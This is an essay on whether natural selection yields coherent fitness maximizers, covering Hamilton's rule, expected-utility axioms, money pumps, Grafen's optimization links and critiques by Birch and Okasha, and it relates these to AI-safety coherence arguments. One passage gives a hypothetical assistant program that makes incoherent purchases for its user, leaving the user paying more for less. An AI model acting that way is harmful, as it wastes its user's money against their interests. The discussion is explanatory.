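# Does natural selection produce coherent maximizers? The evidence from evolved organisms

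## Fitness, inclusive fitness and consistent choice

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more offspring than their rivals do. Over more than three billion years, it has produced organisms that find food, avoid predators, choose mates and raise young with a skill that looks purposeful. Biologists often predict what an animal will do by working out which behavior would maximize its reproductive success. In economics, a rational agent similarly chooses as though it were maximizing a single quantity, its utility. Behavioral biologists have long asked whether selection tends to produce such agents. The question is newer in AI safety, where some researchers expect competition to push AI systems in the same direction.

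### Fitness and help to relatives

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in inherited ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Suppose a population reproduces by copying, and a new type leaves 1.1 surviving offspring per parent where the old type leaves 1.0. If the new type starts as 1% of the population, its ratio to the old type grows by 10% each generation, and it is in the majority after 49 generations. This happens without foresight, and no individual has to want it.

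An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Because this is an expected value, the best-adapted tree in a forest has high fitness even if lightning kills it. Strength and health increase fitness only to the extent that they increase the expected number of offspring.

Counting an organism's own offspring leaves a puzzle, since many animals spend effort on the young of others. The biologist W. D. Hamilton offered a solution in 1964. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread, because relatives are likelier than strangers to carry copies of it. Inclusive fitness extends the count accordingly: it is an organism's own reproduction without help from others, plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* give a looser version, which adds in the whole weighted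 output of kin. Taken literally, that counts the same chick in several relatives' totals and credits an animal with nephews it did nothing for.)

According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Hamilton's rule states that selection makes a trait more common if and only if rb − c > 0, where r is the relatedness between the animal that acts and the animal that benefits, b is the benefit, and c is the cost to the actor. All three are population statistics, which an animal need not know.

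*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* applies Hamilton's rule to a wild bird. Some adult long-tailed tits help to feed another pair's chicks. A helper raises each chick's chance of surviving to join the breeding population by 0.062, and a brood has 8.9 chicks, a fraction 0.53 of them male, so one helper adds about 0.29 surviving sons. Multiplying by the helper's average relatedness to the brood, 0.16, gives a benefit of about 0.047. Helping also improves the father's survival, which adds roughly 0.001. But helping lowers the helper's own chance of surviving by 0.23. It would have had a 0.26 chance of producing a surviving son the next year, with a relatedness of 0.48 to that son, so the loss is 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48, or 0.0287. The total benefit of about 0.048 exceeds this loss, so the rule holds. If helpers' relatedness to the brood were much below 0.1, helping would reduce their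 inclusive fitness.

Adoption is rarer among red squirrels, which live alone. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* records five adoptions of orphans among 2,230 litters over 19 years. In all five, the adopter was related to the orphan and the condition rb > c held. No squirrel adopted an orphan that had no kin nearby. Five is a small sample, but the pattern is what Hamilton's rule predicts.

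Biologists still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. The classic version assumes that the effects of helping add up, but the commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* points out that in real cooperation they often don't. Two helpers may achieve far more than twice what one does, or hardly more than one. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) derives a nested family of rules, with simpler ones as special cases, so that a biologist can pick the one that suits the interaction. According to the commentary, however, neither van Veelen's method nor the older general form, which fits r, b and c by linear regression, predicts the outcome of selection, because the user has to supply the outcome in advance. The original rule can predict it, at least in favorable conditions. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, which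 used evolving robots, the rule always gave the right conditions for altruism to evolve, even though selection was strong and the robots' genes interacted in ways the theory assumes they don't. But the costs and benefits of helping did add up in that system, so the experiment does not test van Veelen's main concern.

### What consistent choice requires

An agent's choices are coherent if they obey consistency rules that allow one stable utility function to represent them. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. The best-known consistency rule is transitivity, which requires that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. The ordering of numbers is also transitive, so no utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle.

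Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the preference between two options does not change when a third is added or removed. Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. It is useful for studying animals because they rarely choose the same thing every time. Suppose a bird picks a small seed nearby on 60% of trials and a large seed far away on 40%. An experimenter adds a third seed, and the bird now picks the near seed on 35% of trials, the far seed on 38% and the new one on 27%. The bird's preference between the original two has reversed, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it picks neither of them more often than before, so regularity holds. If the far seed's share had risen to 50%, the bird would have violated regularity too. That violation is harder to excuse, because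 an added option should only take choices away from the existing ones.

Choice under risk needs more. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which conditions make an agent an expected-utility maximizer, meaning that its choices fit the probability-weighted average of some utility function. Their objects of choice are lotteries, which attach a probability to each possible outcome. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the four axioms in plain words:

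- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

The independence axiom concerns what the gambles contain, whereas independence of irrelevant alternatives, despite its similar name, concerns which other options are available.

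If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M (likes it at least as much) exactly when

Σ L(ω)·u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)·u(ω),

where the sum runs over the outcomes ω and L(ω) is the probability of ω in lottery L. The function is unique up to a change of scale and zero point, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utility need not track quantity. A bird with utilities of 0 for no prey, 0.8 for one and 1 for two will take one prey for certain over an even chance of two or none, since 0.8 beats 0.5, although the average catch is the same.

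The usual argument for obeying these axioms is the money pump. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor in 1955 who is considering three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige is worth the small drop in pay, but he prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor is then back to A and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

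A good objection is that a professor who knows the whole sequence in advance will see that accepting the second trade leads to the third, and so to A minus his payments. He prefers C to that, so he stops after the first trade and keeps C. The book accepts this objection and changes the pump so that the payment comes first. The dean first offers to let the professor pay to keep A. If he refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. The professor reasons backward. He would take C at the last offer, so he would take B at the second, since he prefers B to C. Refusing to pay therefore means ending with B, and he prefers A with a small loss to B. He pays because he looks ahead, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. The book finds similarly compelling pumps for completeness and independence, but only something close to one for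 continuity.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that being exploitable leads an agent to fix its own inconsistent preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to reform, and is able to change its preferences. Natural selection doesn't require most of these conditions, since an animal need not notice that its preferences are cyclic if animals without the cycle outbreed it. But the size of the loss still matters. If a bird prefers food A to B, B to C, and C to A, the cycle does it no harm unless it meets the foods in an order that leads it round the cycle.

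### Maximizing without having a goal

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes that a utility function fits the choices, but not that the agent computes that function or anything else. Behavior that an optimization model predicts is called as-if maximization, whether or not the organism represents the goal. Robert A. Wilson gives the example of a cactus in his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Biologists can usefully treat the cactus as an agent with the goal of surviving and its spines as a strategy for keeping off herbivores, even though a cactus has no mind.

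Okasha argues that describing an organism as having a goal requires its traits to have evolved for one overall end, its fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. Some flowering plants partly fail it because genes in their mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing bodies) make them male-sterile. Male sterility spreads the mitochondrial genes, but no one can sensibly call it a goal of the plant. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, in plants as in people, so one conflicting set of genes need not rule out the description. He seems right, though it follows that "the organism maximizes" is at best an approximation.

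### Coherence and fitness are separate questions

*The roots of rationality* distinguishes three senses of "rational", which concern the quality of the reasoning behind a decision, the consistency of the choices, and their contribution to fitness. Organisms may not reason at all, so the questions here are whether their choices fit some stable utility function and, if so, whether that function is fitness.

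People merge the two for an understandable reason. If selection maximizes fitness and rational agents maximize utility, organisms ought to be rational deciders. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) begins from that expectation and then notes violations in starlings, hummingbirds, amoebas and honeybees. But the answers can vary separately:

| | Behavior serves fitness | Behavior does not serve fitness |
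|---|---|---|
| **Choices fit one stable utility function** | A starling ranks food sources consistently by how soon and how probably they pay | An animal always takes the sweeter food, in surroundings where sugar shortens its life |
| **Choices fit no stable utility function** | A forager's ranking of two foods flips when a third appears, and it leaves more offspring as a result | A bird burns energy flying from patch A to C to B and back to A, and gains nothing |

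Starlings are a real example. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik report that the birds chose consistently. Starlings are also among the violators above, so they appear on both sides of the evidence. The experiment measured choices rather than offspring, so placing the starling in the left-hand column rests on the reasonable guess that prompt, reliable food helps it breed.

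The sugar-eater matters most for the argument about AI. Its choices are perfectly coherent, so it cannot be money-pumped, but it maximizes sweetness, a proxy that correlated with fitness in the conditions its ancestors lived in. Showing that an animal is coherent therefore does not show that it pursues what selection selected for.

The forager in the lower left looks like a contradiction, since fitness is a number and numbers cannot run in circles. It is possible because an experimenter describes the options as "food one" and "food two", while their value to the animal depends on things the description omits, such as its hunger or what the presence of a third food indicates about the next hour. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, make the case that selection can favor breaches of both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.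 (Describe the options finely enough, of course, and any behavior at all counts as maximizing something.)

AI researchers cite organisms because theory doesn't settle whether selection produces coherent maximizers. Levine argues that agents with intransitive preferences end up poorer, so competition may over time select for agents that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. Life on Earth is the longest-running case on which to test this conjecture. Interpretations of the evidence fall roughly into four camps.

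Some hold that selection produces organisms that behave as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. Others hold that selection maximizes nothing in general. Okasha's view is close to this second one. According to Wilson, he finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists who treat organisms as well adapted must defend that on empirical grounds. A third group sees organisms as adaptation-executers, which run evolved mechanisms that served fitness in the past but do not pursue fitness itself, as with the sugar-eater.

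McNamara and colleagues hold the remaining view, that choices which maximize fitness can look inconsistent. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of odd choices in capuchins, similarly concludes that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence". But it leaves to future work how much such choices affect the monkeys' fitness. Without that measurement, an odd choice could belong in either cell of the table's bottom row.

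## The case that selection produces organisms that act as maximizers

Two arguments support the view that selection makes organisms behave as if they were maximizing their fitness. AI researchers mostly use the first, which is that inconsistent choices waste resources and selection removes wasteful types. The second comes from the biologist Alan Grafen, who has proved mathematical links between changes in gene frequency and the maximization of fitness.

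### How selection removes waste

A choice is dominated if the organism had an alternative that was better in some respect and worse in none. A bird that burns energy flying from patch A to C to B and back to A makes a dominated choice, since it could have stayed at A. Suppose this habit is inherited and reduces a bird's number of offspring by 1%. The ratio of circling birds to their rivals then falls by 1% each generation, and after 500 generations it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its starting value. If the two types were equally common at the start, fewer than one bird in 150 now flies in circles. A habit that reduces offspring by 0.1% takes about ten times as long to become that rare, which is still quick on an evolutionary timescale, though some losses are too small for selection to remove.

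The argument also covers waste that is harder to see than flying in circles. Suppose a bird feeds in two places where hawks are equally dangerous. In the open field it accepts an extra minute of exposure for 5 calories, but at the edge of the wood it refuses an extra minute for 20. Neither choice looks wasteful by itself, but if the bird spent a minute less in the field and a minute more by the wood, it would gain 15 calories at no extra risk. A bird avoids this kind of loss only by trading food against danger at the same rate everywhere, which amounts to maximizing calories minus a constant times minutes of exposure. Selection favors the rate that matches how food and danger affect the number of offspring. So the argument, if it works, leads to an organism that behaves as if it were maximizing fitness.

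*Agency and Coherence*, an essay on AI, describes a population of replicators with random reflexes that turn one local situation into another. Some have reflexes that turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others never undo their own work, so they reach any given situation more reliably and spread if that situation helps them reproduce. The pressure on inconsistent replicators grows once consistent ones are common, because consistent agents can seek them out and take their resources, whereas in a lifeless environment they fall into traps only by chance.

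Greater consistency can also make an organism less fit. A comment on the essay compares an agent that never slips but takes 1 unit of time per step with one that slips on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units. If one slip loses the race, the faster agent is more likely to win on tasks of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over one half, and the careful agent is more likely to win on longer tasks. Selection should therefore remove waste only until removing more would reduce fitness. The resulting animal may be as fit as an animal of its kind can be without being perfectly consistent.

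### How AI researchers use the argument

*Agency and Coherence* quotes the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. An outer optimizer, meaning a process such as selection or training that shapes an agent from outside, tends to remove such losses one by one. Yudkowsky compares the result to arithmetic, where a person doesn't check each step against all the numbers, but a long chain of correct steps still ends in a truth about numbers. He thinks that many local corrections likewise add up to an imperfect approximation of utility maximization. This assumes that the optimizer encounters enough of these losing trades to correct them. It also assumes that the corrections converge on utility, which he believes because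 people have looked for alternatives and know of none.

The selection-theorems program in AI safety tries to turn this kind of reasoning into proofs. A selection theorem shows what properties an agent will have if selection produced it in some broad class of environments. A researcher can get one from a coherence argument, such as the money pump, by adding a process that removes agents that lose resources for nothing. Evolution is one such process, and the training of AI systems is plausibly another. But many coherence arguments assume that the agent has no internal state, such as hunger or memory, and so don't clearly apply to animals. They also require some resource that the agent values only as a means, because otherwise an agent that enjoys trading in circles has wasted nothing. For organisms, selection provides a standard for waste, because a bird that uses energy flying in circles has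 fewer offspring whether or not it enjoys the flight.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest claim against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Shah objects that coherence rules out no behavior, since even a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Grace agrees, but she argues that coherence can still make some behaviors more likely than others. A creature's actual preferences may conflict even when an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 more than at first and cannot attend the classes. An observer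 could suppose that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

Grace calls this pressure a force for coherence. An agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She works out the details only for self-reform and expects the rest to be similar. Natural selection differs in an important way, because it acts on preferences only through their effects on reproduction. It removes a creature that wants only to twitch, even if its preferences are coherent, and it doesn't remove conflicts between preferences that have no effect on the number of offspring.

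She also leaves open how strong the force is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and she cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which people persistently violate expected-utility theory. Other pressures may even favor apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. The waste argument thus establishes the direction of the pressure, but we need observation to estimate how far it has moved any given species.

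### The Price equation

Grafen's argument begins with genes. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, sets out the two pieces of mathematics that he wants to connect, of which one describes how gene frequencies change and the other describes design. For the first he uses an equation that George Price published in 1970:

w̄·Δp̄ = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ) + E(wᵢ·Δpᵢ)

The terms refer to a population of parents and their offspring:

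- pᵢ is the frequency of a gene within individual i. In a species with two copies of each gene, it is 0, ½ or 1.
- wᵢ is the number of i's successful gametes, the eggs or sperm that went into offspring. This is the measure of fitness in Grafen's simplest model, and w̄ is its average.
- Δp̄ is the change in the gene's average frequency from parents to offspring.
- Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ) is the covariance of the two across the population. It is positive if carriers of the gene reproduce more than others, and it represents selection.
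- E(wᵢ·Δpᵢ) is the average effect of biased transmission. Δpᵢ is the difference between the gene's frequency in i's successful gametes and its frequency in i. Under fair inheritance this term is zero on average.

In a population of four individuals that reproduce by copying, two carry the gene and leave 3 and 2 offspring, and two lack it and leave 2 and 1. Average success is 2, the covariance is 0.25, and exact copying makes the last term zero, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. A direct count gives the same result, since 5 of the 8 offspring carry the gene, a frequency of 0.625, up from 0.5 among the parents.

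The equation holds for nearly any population because it is a form of bookkeeping, and Grafen writes that such statements have "the arid character of accounting identities". It also holds for any weighted sum of gene frequencies, which he calls a p-score, so it can describe a trait such as height that depends on many genes. It does not specify how gametes combine into individual offspring, so applying it repeatedly cannot simulate evolution over many generations.

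### The optimization program

The second piece of mathematics is an optimization program, which contains no genes or generations. It has three parts: a strategy φ, which here is any phenotype the organism might have; a set Φ of strategies that physiology, physics and available information allow; and a function f, called the maximand, that gives the success of each strategy. The problem is to find the φ in Φ for which f(φ) is highest. A biologist can write this problem down without claiming that any animal solves it.

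If mothers in some bird species can lay one to five eggs, and raise on average 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.2 chicks respectively, then laying four eggs maximizes the average number of chicks raised. To connect this kind of optimization program with the Price equation, Grafen sets f, the quantity being maximized, equal to the number of successful gametes.

Grafen says there is scope for selection if the average of any p-score is changing. The p-score can be hypothetical, with an arbitrary number assigned to each individual, so there is scope whenever individuals differ in reproductive success. There is potential for selection, also called potential for positive selection, when some phenotype in the set Φ that an individual lacks would spread if it appeared.

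Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, proved links between these conditions and the program for animals that do not affect one another's reproduction. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, proves four such links for social animals. In terms of the clutches, they are:

- If every individual solves the program, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. Every bird lays four eggs.
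- If all do equally well but could do better, there is potential without scope. Every bird lays three eggs, and a gene for laying four would spread.
- If some do better than others, there is scope, and the expected change in any p-score equals its covariance with success in the program. Some birds lay three eggs and some four, and genes for four become more common.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual solves the program.

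The proof of the fourth link uses reproductive success itself as a p-score. Its covariance with success is then the variance of success. If there is no scope for selection, that variance is zero, so all individuals do equally well. If there is also no potential, no available alternative would do better, so every individual is at the maximum.

Luck complicates this, since lightning may kill a well-designed bird. In the version with uncertainty, Grafen assumes that all individuals face the same chances, although their luck may differ. The quantity maximized is the organism's expected success relative to the population average in the same conditions. Grafen points out in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that relative numbers matter because one offspring added to a population of ten is a 10% contribution, whereas a thousand offspring in a population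 of a million are only 0.1%.

For social animals, the quantity to be maximized becomes the expected relative effect on inclusive fitness. An organism that solves this version of the problem must behave as if it held correct prior probabilities, updated them properly on what it observed, and chose the action with the highest expected value. Any organism that does this, even a plant, acts as an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is relative inclusive fitness.

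### What the links say about equilibrium

The fourth link establishes that if a population has neither scope nor potential for selection, then its members are maximizing. Grafen says his results don't show when a population will be optimal, "nor even whether that is to be expected". He thinks they suggest that equilibrium will often be at or near a state where all individuals are optimal, but confirming this would take further assumptions about how genes change over time.

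The condition is also stricter than it sounds. Gene frequencies can stay constant while individuals differ in success, and there is then still scope for selection in his sense, because hypothetical p-scores count too. An optimum is only the best option in Φ. If no mutation in the bird species could produce a fourth egg, birds that lay three would solve the program, and we would learn little about how well designed they are from a proof that they do.

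The inclusive-fitness version needs stronger assumptions. The effects of help from different individuals must be additive, and an action's effects must depend only on the actor. Fitness must not depend on how common a trait is, and all individuals must face the same problems. Grafen acknowledges that additivity is often unrealistic. The later paper *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the project to populations with different classes of individual, such as the sexes, and to changing environments, but adds no new links to optimization programs.

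### The individual as a maximizing agent

The project is meant to justify a method biologists already use. Behavioral ecologists treat the individual animal as an agent choosing among options to maximize its fitness, and they test the resulting predictions. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, give the examples of how many eggs a bird should lay in a year and how much food a cub should leave for its sibling. The researcher needs to know how the behavior affects reproduction and how closely the animals are related, but not which genes are behind the behavior. Biologists call this shortcut the phenotypic gambit. According to Levin and Grafen, most people who study animal behavior in the field or the laboratory have worked this way for nearly 40 years.

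Grafen values the analogy because it sums up the effects of many genes in one quantity and requires biologists to state exactly what problem a trait solves. It also gives a precise meaning to words such as "selfish" and "conflict", which he thinks biologists cannot do without. Because every trait has the same maximand, he expects an animal's liver, heart and brain to work together as if for a common goal.

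This holds only for genes that share a pattern of inheritance. A man with one son and one daughter has passed his Y chromosome to the son, his X to the daughter and his mitochondria to neither, so these parts of his genome have different maximands and selection can put them in conflict. Grafen argues that complex organs take many genes to build, so a small group of genes with its own maximand is unlikely to build one, and the larger group will tend to prevail. The smaller group does sometimes prevail, as in plants whose mitochondrial genes cause male sterility, but there it affects one trait and not the design of the whole plant.

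Supporters of the analogy also have to say what the animal maximizes. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, require that the organism control the quantity and that selection favor genes that increase it. An animal's total number of offspring, including those it owes to others' help, predicts gene frequencies in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. But as Levin and Grafen argue, the animal cannot control this number, because it depends on whether the animal's partners carry genes for helping. Inclusive fitness excludes the offspring owed to others' help, so the animal can control it.

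Fromhage and Jennions propose replacing inclusive fitness with folk inclusive fitness, which adds back the help an animal receives. Wild and West test it on a gene that makes an animal give up c offspring so that its full siblings have b more in total. By Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads if ½b > c. Folk inclusive fitness credits the animal with ½b for the help it gives and another ½b for the help it can expect from siblings with the same gene. It therefore wrongly implies that the gene spreads whenever b > c, because it counts the same benefit twice. Fromhage and Jennions propose a correction, but Wild and West find that it only cancels the error and restores the predictions of inclusive fitness.

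When the effects of helping don't simply add together, it is unclear how much of a joint gain belongs to each animal. Levin and Grafen concede that inclusive fitness is then hard even to define, and they defend it as an approximation. Their 2021 paper, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, narrows the problem by assuming that animals can mix phenotypes, showing each with some probability. Under that assumption, inclusive fitness is maximized in models where critics had looked for this result and not found it. Wild and West likewise call as-if maximization "an incredibly useful approximation". That is a weaker claim than a theorem, but a good approximation is all that working biologists need, and field tests can show whether this one is good.

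### Grafen's reply to the skeptics

Many population geneticists deny that selection maximizes anything. Grafen traces the dispute to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. Mathematicians took the theorem to mean that a population's average fitness never falls, and showed that this is false except in special cases. Warren Ewens rejected the theorem on those grounds in his standard 1979 textbook. By the 2004 edition, he had distinguished that claim from Fisher's actual theorem, which is true very generally.

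Grafen replies that behavioral ecologists use "fitness maximization" to mean that an individual's traits, such as the shape of its eye, are the best available for its reproduction. They never meant average fitness, which depends on the frequencies of all the genotypes in the population, and no individual can vary those. Grafen's *The formal darwinism project in outline* makes the same point in terms of dynamics, stating that fitness maximization is not a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction as a system changes, as height does for water running downhill. When fitness is measured relative to the population average, its average is always 1, so it is meaningless to claim that selection raises it.

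Grafen is right that falling average fitness does not refute the behavioral ecologists. But this doesn't show that organisms are at their maximum. His links between selection and optimality can support that conclusion only if the population has reached the right kind of equilibrium. Okasha and Paternotte share his project's aims but doubt, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, that the links justify the behavioral ecologists' practice. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that the phrase "fitness maximization" can cover. In his response to commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admits to some overselling, including on whether the project covers all organic design, but he does not answer whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design at all.

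## The case that selection maximizes nothing in general

Population geneticists have long built models in which natural selection fails to maximize fitness, but the models don't all refute the same claim. Birch separates four senses of maximization in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Each concerns either the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual in it, and describes either the state in which selection comes to rest or the direction in which selection pushes.

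| | Where selection comes to rest | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Average fitness of the population** | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
| **Fitness of each individual** | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest traits available to it | Selection reliably moves a population toward that state |

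The claims about averages come from the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of a population climbing a landscape whose height is the population's average fitness. The claims about individuals are closer to what behavioral ecologists assume.

The claims about averages are true in a simple enough model, where average fitness rises until it reaches a peak. The model assumes that only one gene affects fitness, that it does so only through survival, that individuals mate at random, and that the fitness of each genotype (each combination of gene copies) does not depend on how common it is.

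### A harmful gene that persists

Even in that simple model, the claims about individuals can fail. The usual example is sickle-cell anemia. A child who inherits two normal copies of the gene (AA) has no special protection against malaria, a child with one sickle copy (AS) is resistant, and a child with two (SS) has sickle-cell anemia. Suppose that where malaria is common, the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS are 0.9, 1 and 0.2.

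While the sickle copy is rare, nearly all copies are in resistant AS children, so it spreads. As it spreads, more copies end up together in SS children. If q is the frequency of the sickle copy, the average fitness of a sickle copy is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.2, and that of a normal copy is (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 1. The two are equal when q is 1/9, or about 11%. Selection lowers q when it is above this value and raises it when it is below, so the equilibrium is stable. At equilibrium, 79% of newborns are AA, 20% are AS and 1% are SS. About 80% therefore lack the best genotype, AS, and selection does not reduce that share any further.

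The population's average fitness is the highest that any frequency of the sickle copy can give under random mating. It is 0.911, compared with 0.9 if the sickle copy were absent. So in this case the claim about average fitness holds, but the claim about individuals fails.

Selection can also move a population away from the state in which everyone has the best genotype. Suppose every individual starts as AS. Their children are 25% AA, 50% AS and 25% SS, and average fitness drops from 1 to 0.775. Selection then reduces the frequency of the sickle copy from 50% toward 11%. Average fitness recovers, but the share of newborns with the best genotype falls from a half to a fifth.

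### When average fitness falls

The claims about averages fail once the model includes a second gene. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness decreases over time and the population settles far from any peak. Selection depends only on how well a gene's present carriers do, but sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that raises a parent's fitness in one combination can lower the offspring's fitness in another.

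Average fitness can also fall through frequency dependence, where a trait's fitness depends on how common it and competing traits are. The prisoner's dilemma shows this without any genetic complications. Suppose animals reproduce by copying, meet in random pairs, and have one offspring each before the effects of the meeting. A cooperator gives its partner 0.3 extra offspring and has 0.1 fewer itself, while a defector gives nothing. Two cooperators then have 1.2 offspring each, and two defectors have 1.0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 1.3 and the cooperator 0.9. Defectors therefore have more offspring than cooperators on average, and as they replace them, average fitness falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

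A defector has 0.1 more offspring than it would have had by cooperating, whatever its partner does. If 99% of the animals cooperate at first, it takes about 100 generations for 99% to defect. A population that grew by a fifth each generation now only replaces itself. Yet no defector could do better by switching alone, since a lone cooperator would have 0.9 offspring. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. The individual claim can still hold here if "fittest" means fittest given what the others do, and Birch sees this as the claim's main attraction.

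Relatedness between partners doesn't always prevent the decline. In *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, Lehmann and Rousset (2014) derive the conditions under which a selfish gene spreads while average fecundity, the number of offspring produced, falls. The gene's carrier must gain, and its neighbors must lose more than the carrier gains but be too distantly related to it for their loss to stop the gene. In the example, defecting gains the defector 0.1 and takes 0.3 from the partner. At a relatedness of 0.2, the net effect is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.04, so defecting spreads. Relatedness would have to exceed one third to stop it. In some models, this kind of selection drives the population extinct.

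Frequency dependence can even bring a population to rest at a fitness minimum, where every nearby alternative is fitter. Suppose birds evolve medium beaks because medium seeds are the most plentiful. Once nearly all of them have medium beaks, competition for those seeds is so intense that a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better. Theorists call this an evolutionary branching point because the population may then split in two.

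Some populations never settle into a stable state. If type A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C and C outcompetes A, each type can spread in turn without the population getting any closer to an optimum. The three mating types of male side-blotched lizards cycle in this way. Sarkar concludes in *Formal Darwinism* that, under frequency dependence, it is implausible that selection maximizes any quantity closely related to fitness.

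A defender of maximization can treat the population's makeup as part of each individual's environment. Each individual then has a well-defined best option, but that option may no longer be best a generation later, because selection has changed the population's makeup. This gives "optimal" a meaning at any given time, but it doesn't give selection a fixed target.

### Why Fisher's theorem doesn't help

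George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher's fundamental theorem describes only part of the actual change in average fitness. That part equals a variance, so it is never negative, but average fitness can still fall.

The theorem depends on the average effect of a gene variant, which is roughly the change in fitness that would result from giving a random individual one more copy of it. (Fisher defined the average effects as the numbers that best predict individuals' fitness when added together, by least squares.) For a species with two copies of each gene, a simple form of the theorem with one gene is:

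Δ_F W̄ = 2 Σ (P′ᵢ − Pᵢ)·βᵢ = σ²_A / W̄

Here Pᵢ is the frequency of variant i in this generation, P′ᵢ is its frequency in the next, and βᵢ is its average effect. W̄ is average fitness, and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects account for. The left-hand side is the change in average fitness that would occur if the variants' frequencies changed but their average effects did not.

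They often change, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose half of the animals cooperate. Cooperators then have 1.05 offspring on average and defectors 1.15, so the average is 1.1 and the variance between the types is 0.0025. (These animals have one copy of each gene, so the 2 in the formula disappears.) The theorem gives an increase of 0.0025 / 1.1, or 0.0023. A direct calculation agrees, since the defectors' share rises by 0.0227 and each has 0.1 more offspring than a cooperator. The theorem therefore holds, but average fitness still falls by 0.0045 overall, because the additional defectors don't help their partners.

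Birch argues that the increase of 0.0023 can't be selection's own contribution, outweighed by some other force, because selection also changed the gene frequencies that caused the rest of the change. Okasha suggests reading the theorem instead as giving the change that selection would produce in a constant environment. For this to work, the environment has to include the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act without changing their frequencies, so the environment is never constant where those genes affect fitness. This makes the reading trivial, because it excludes the cases in which average fitness doesn't rise.

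Ewens uses the theorem more modestly, to describe the part of the change that a biologist can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

### What Grafen's links leave open

Birch questions the condition for optimality in Grafen's proofs, which concern individuals. The condition is that a population has neither scope nor potential for selection. The sickle-cell example shows that this condition and stable equilibrium can each hold without the other. The equilibrium at a frequency of 11% is stable, but there is still scope for selection because individuals differ in fitness, and potential because a gene that gave malaria resistance without the disease would spread. A population of only AS individuals has neither, since everyone is equally fit and no available alternative is better, but it leaves that state in one generation.

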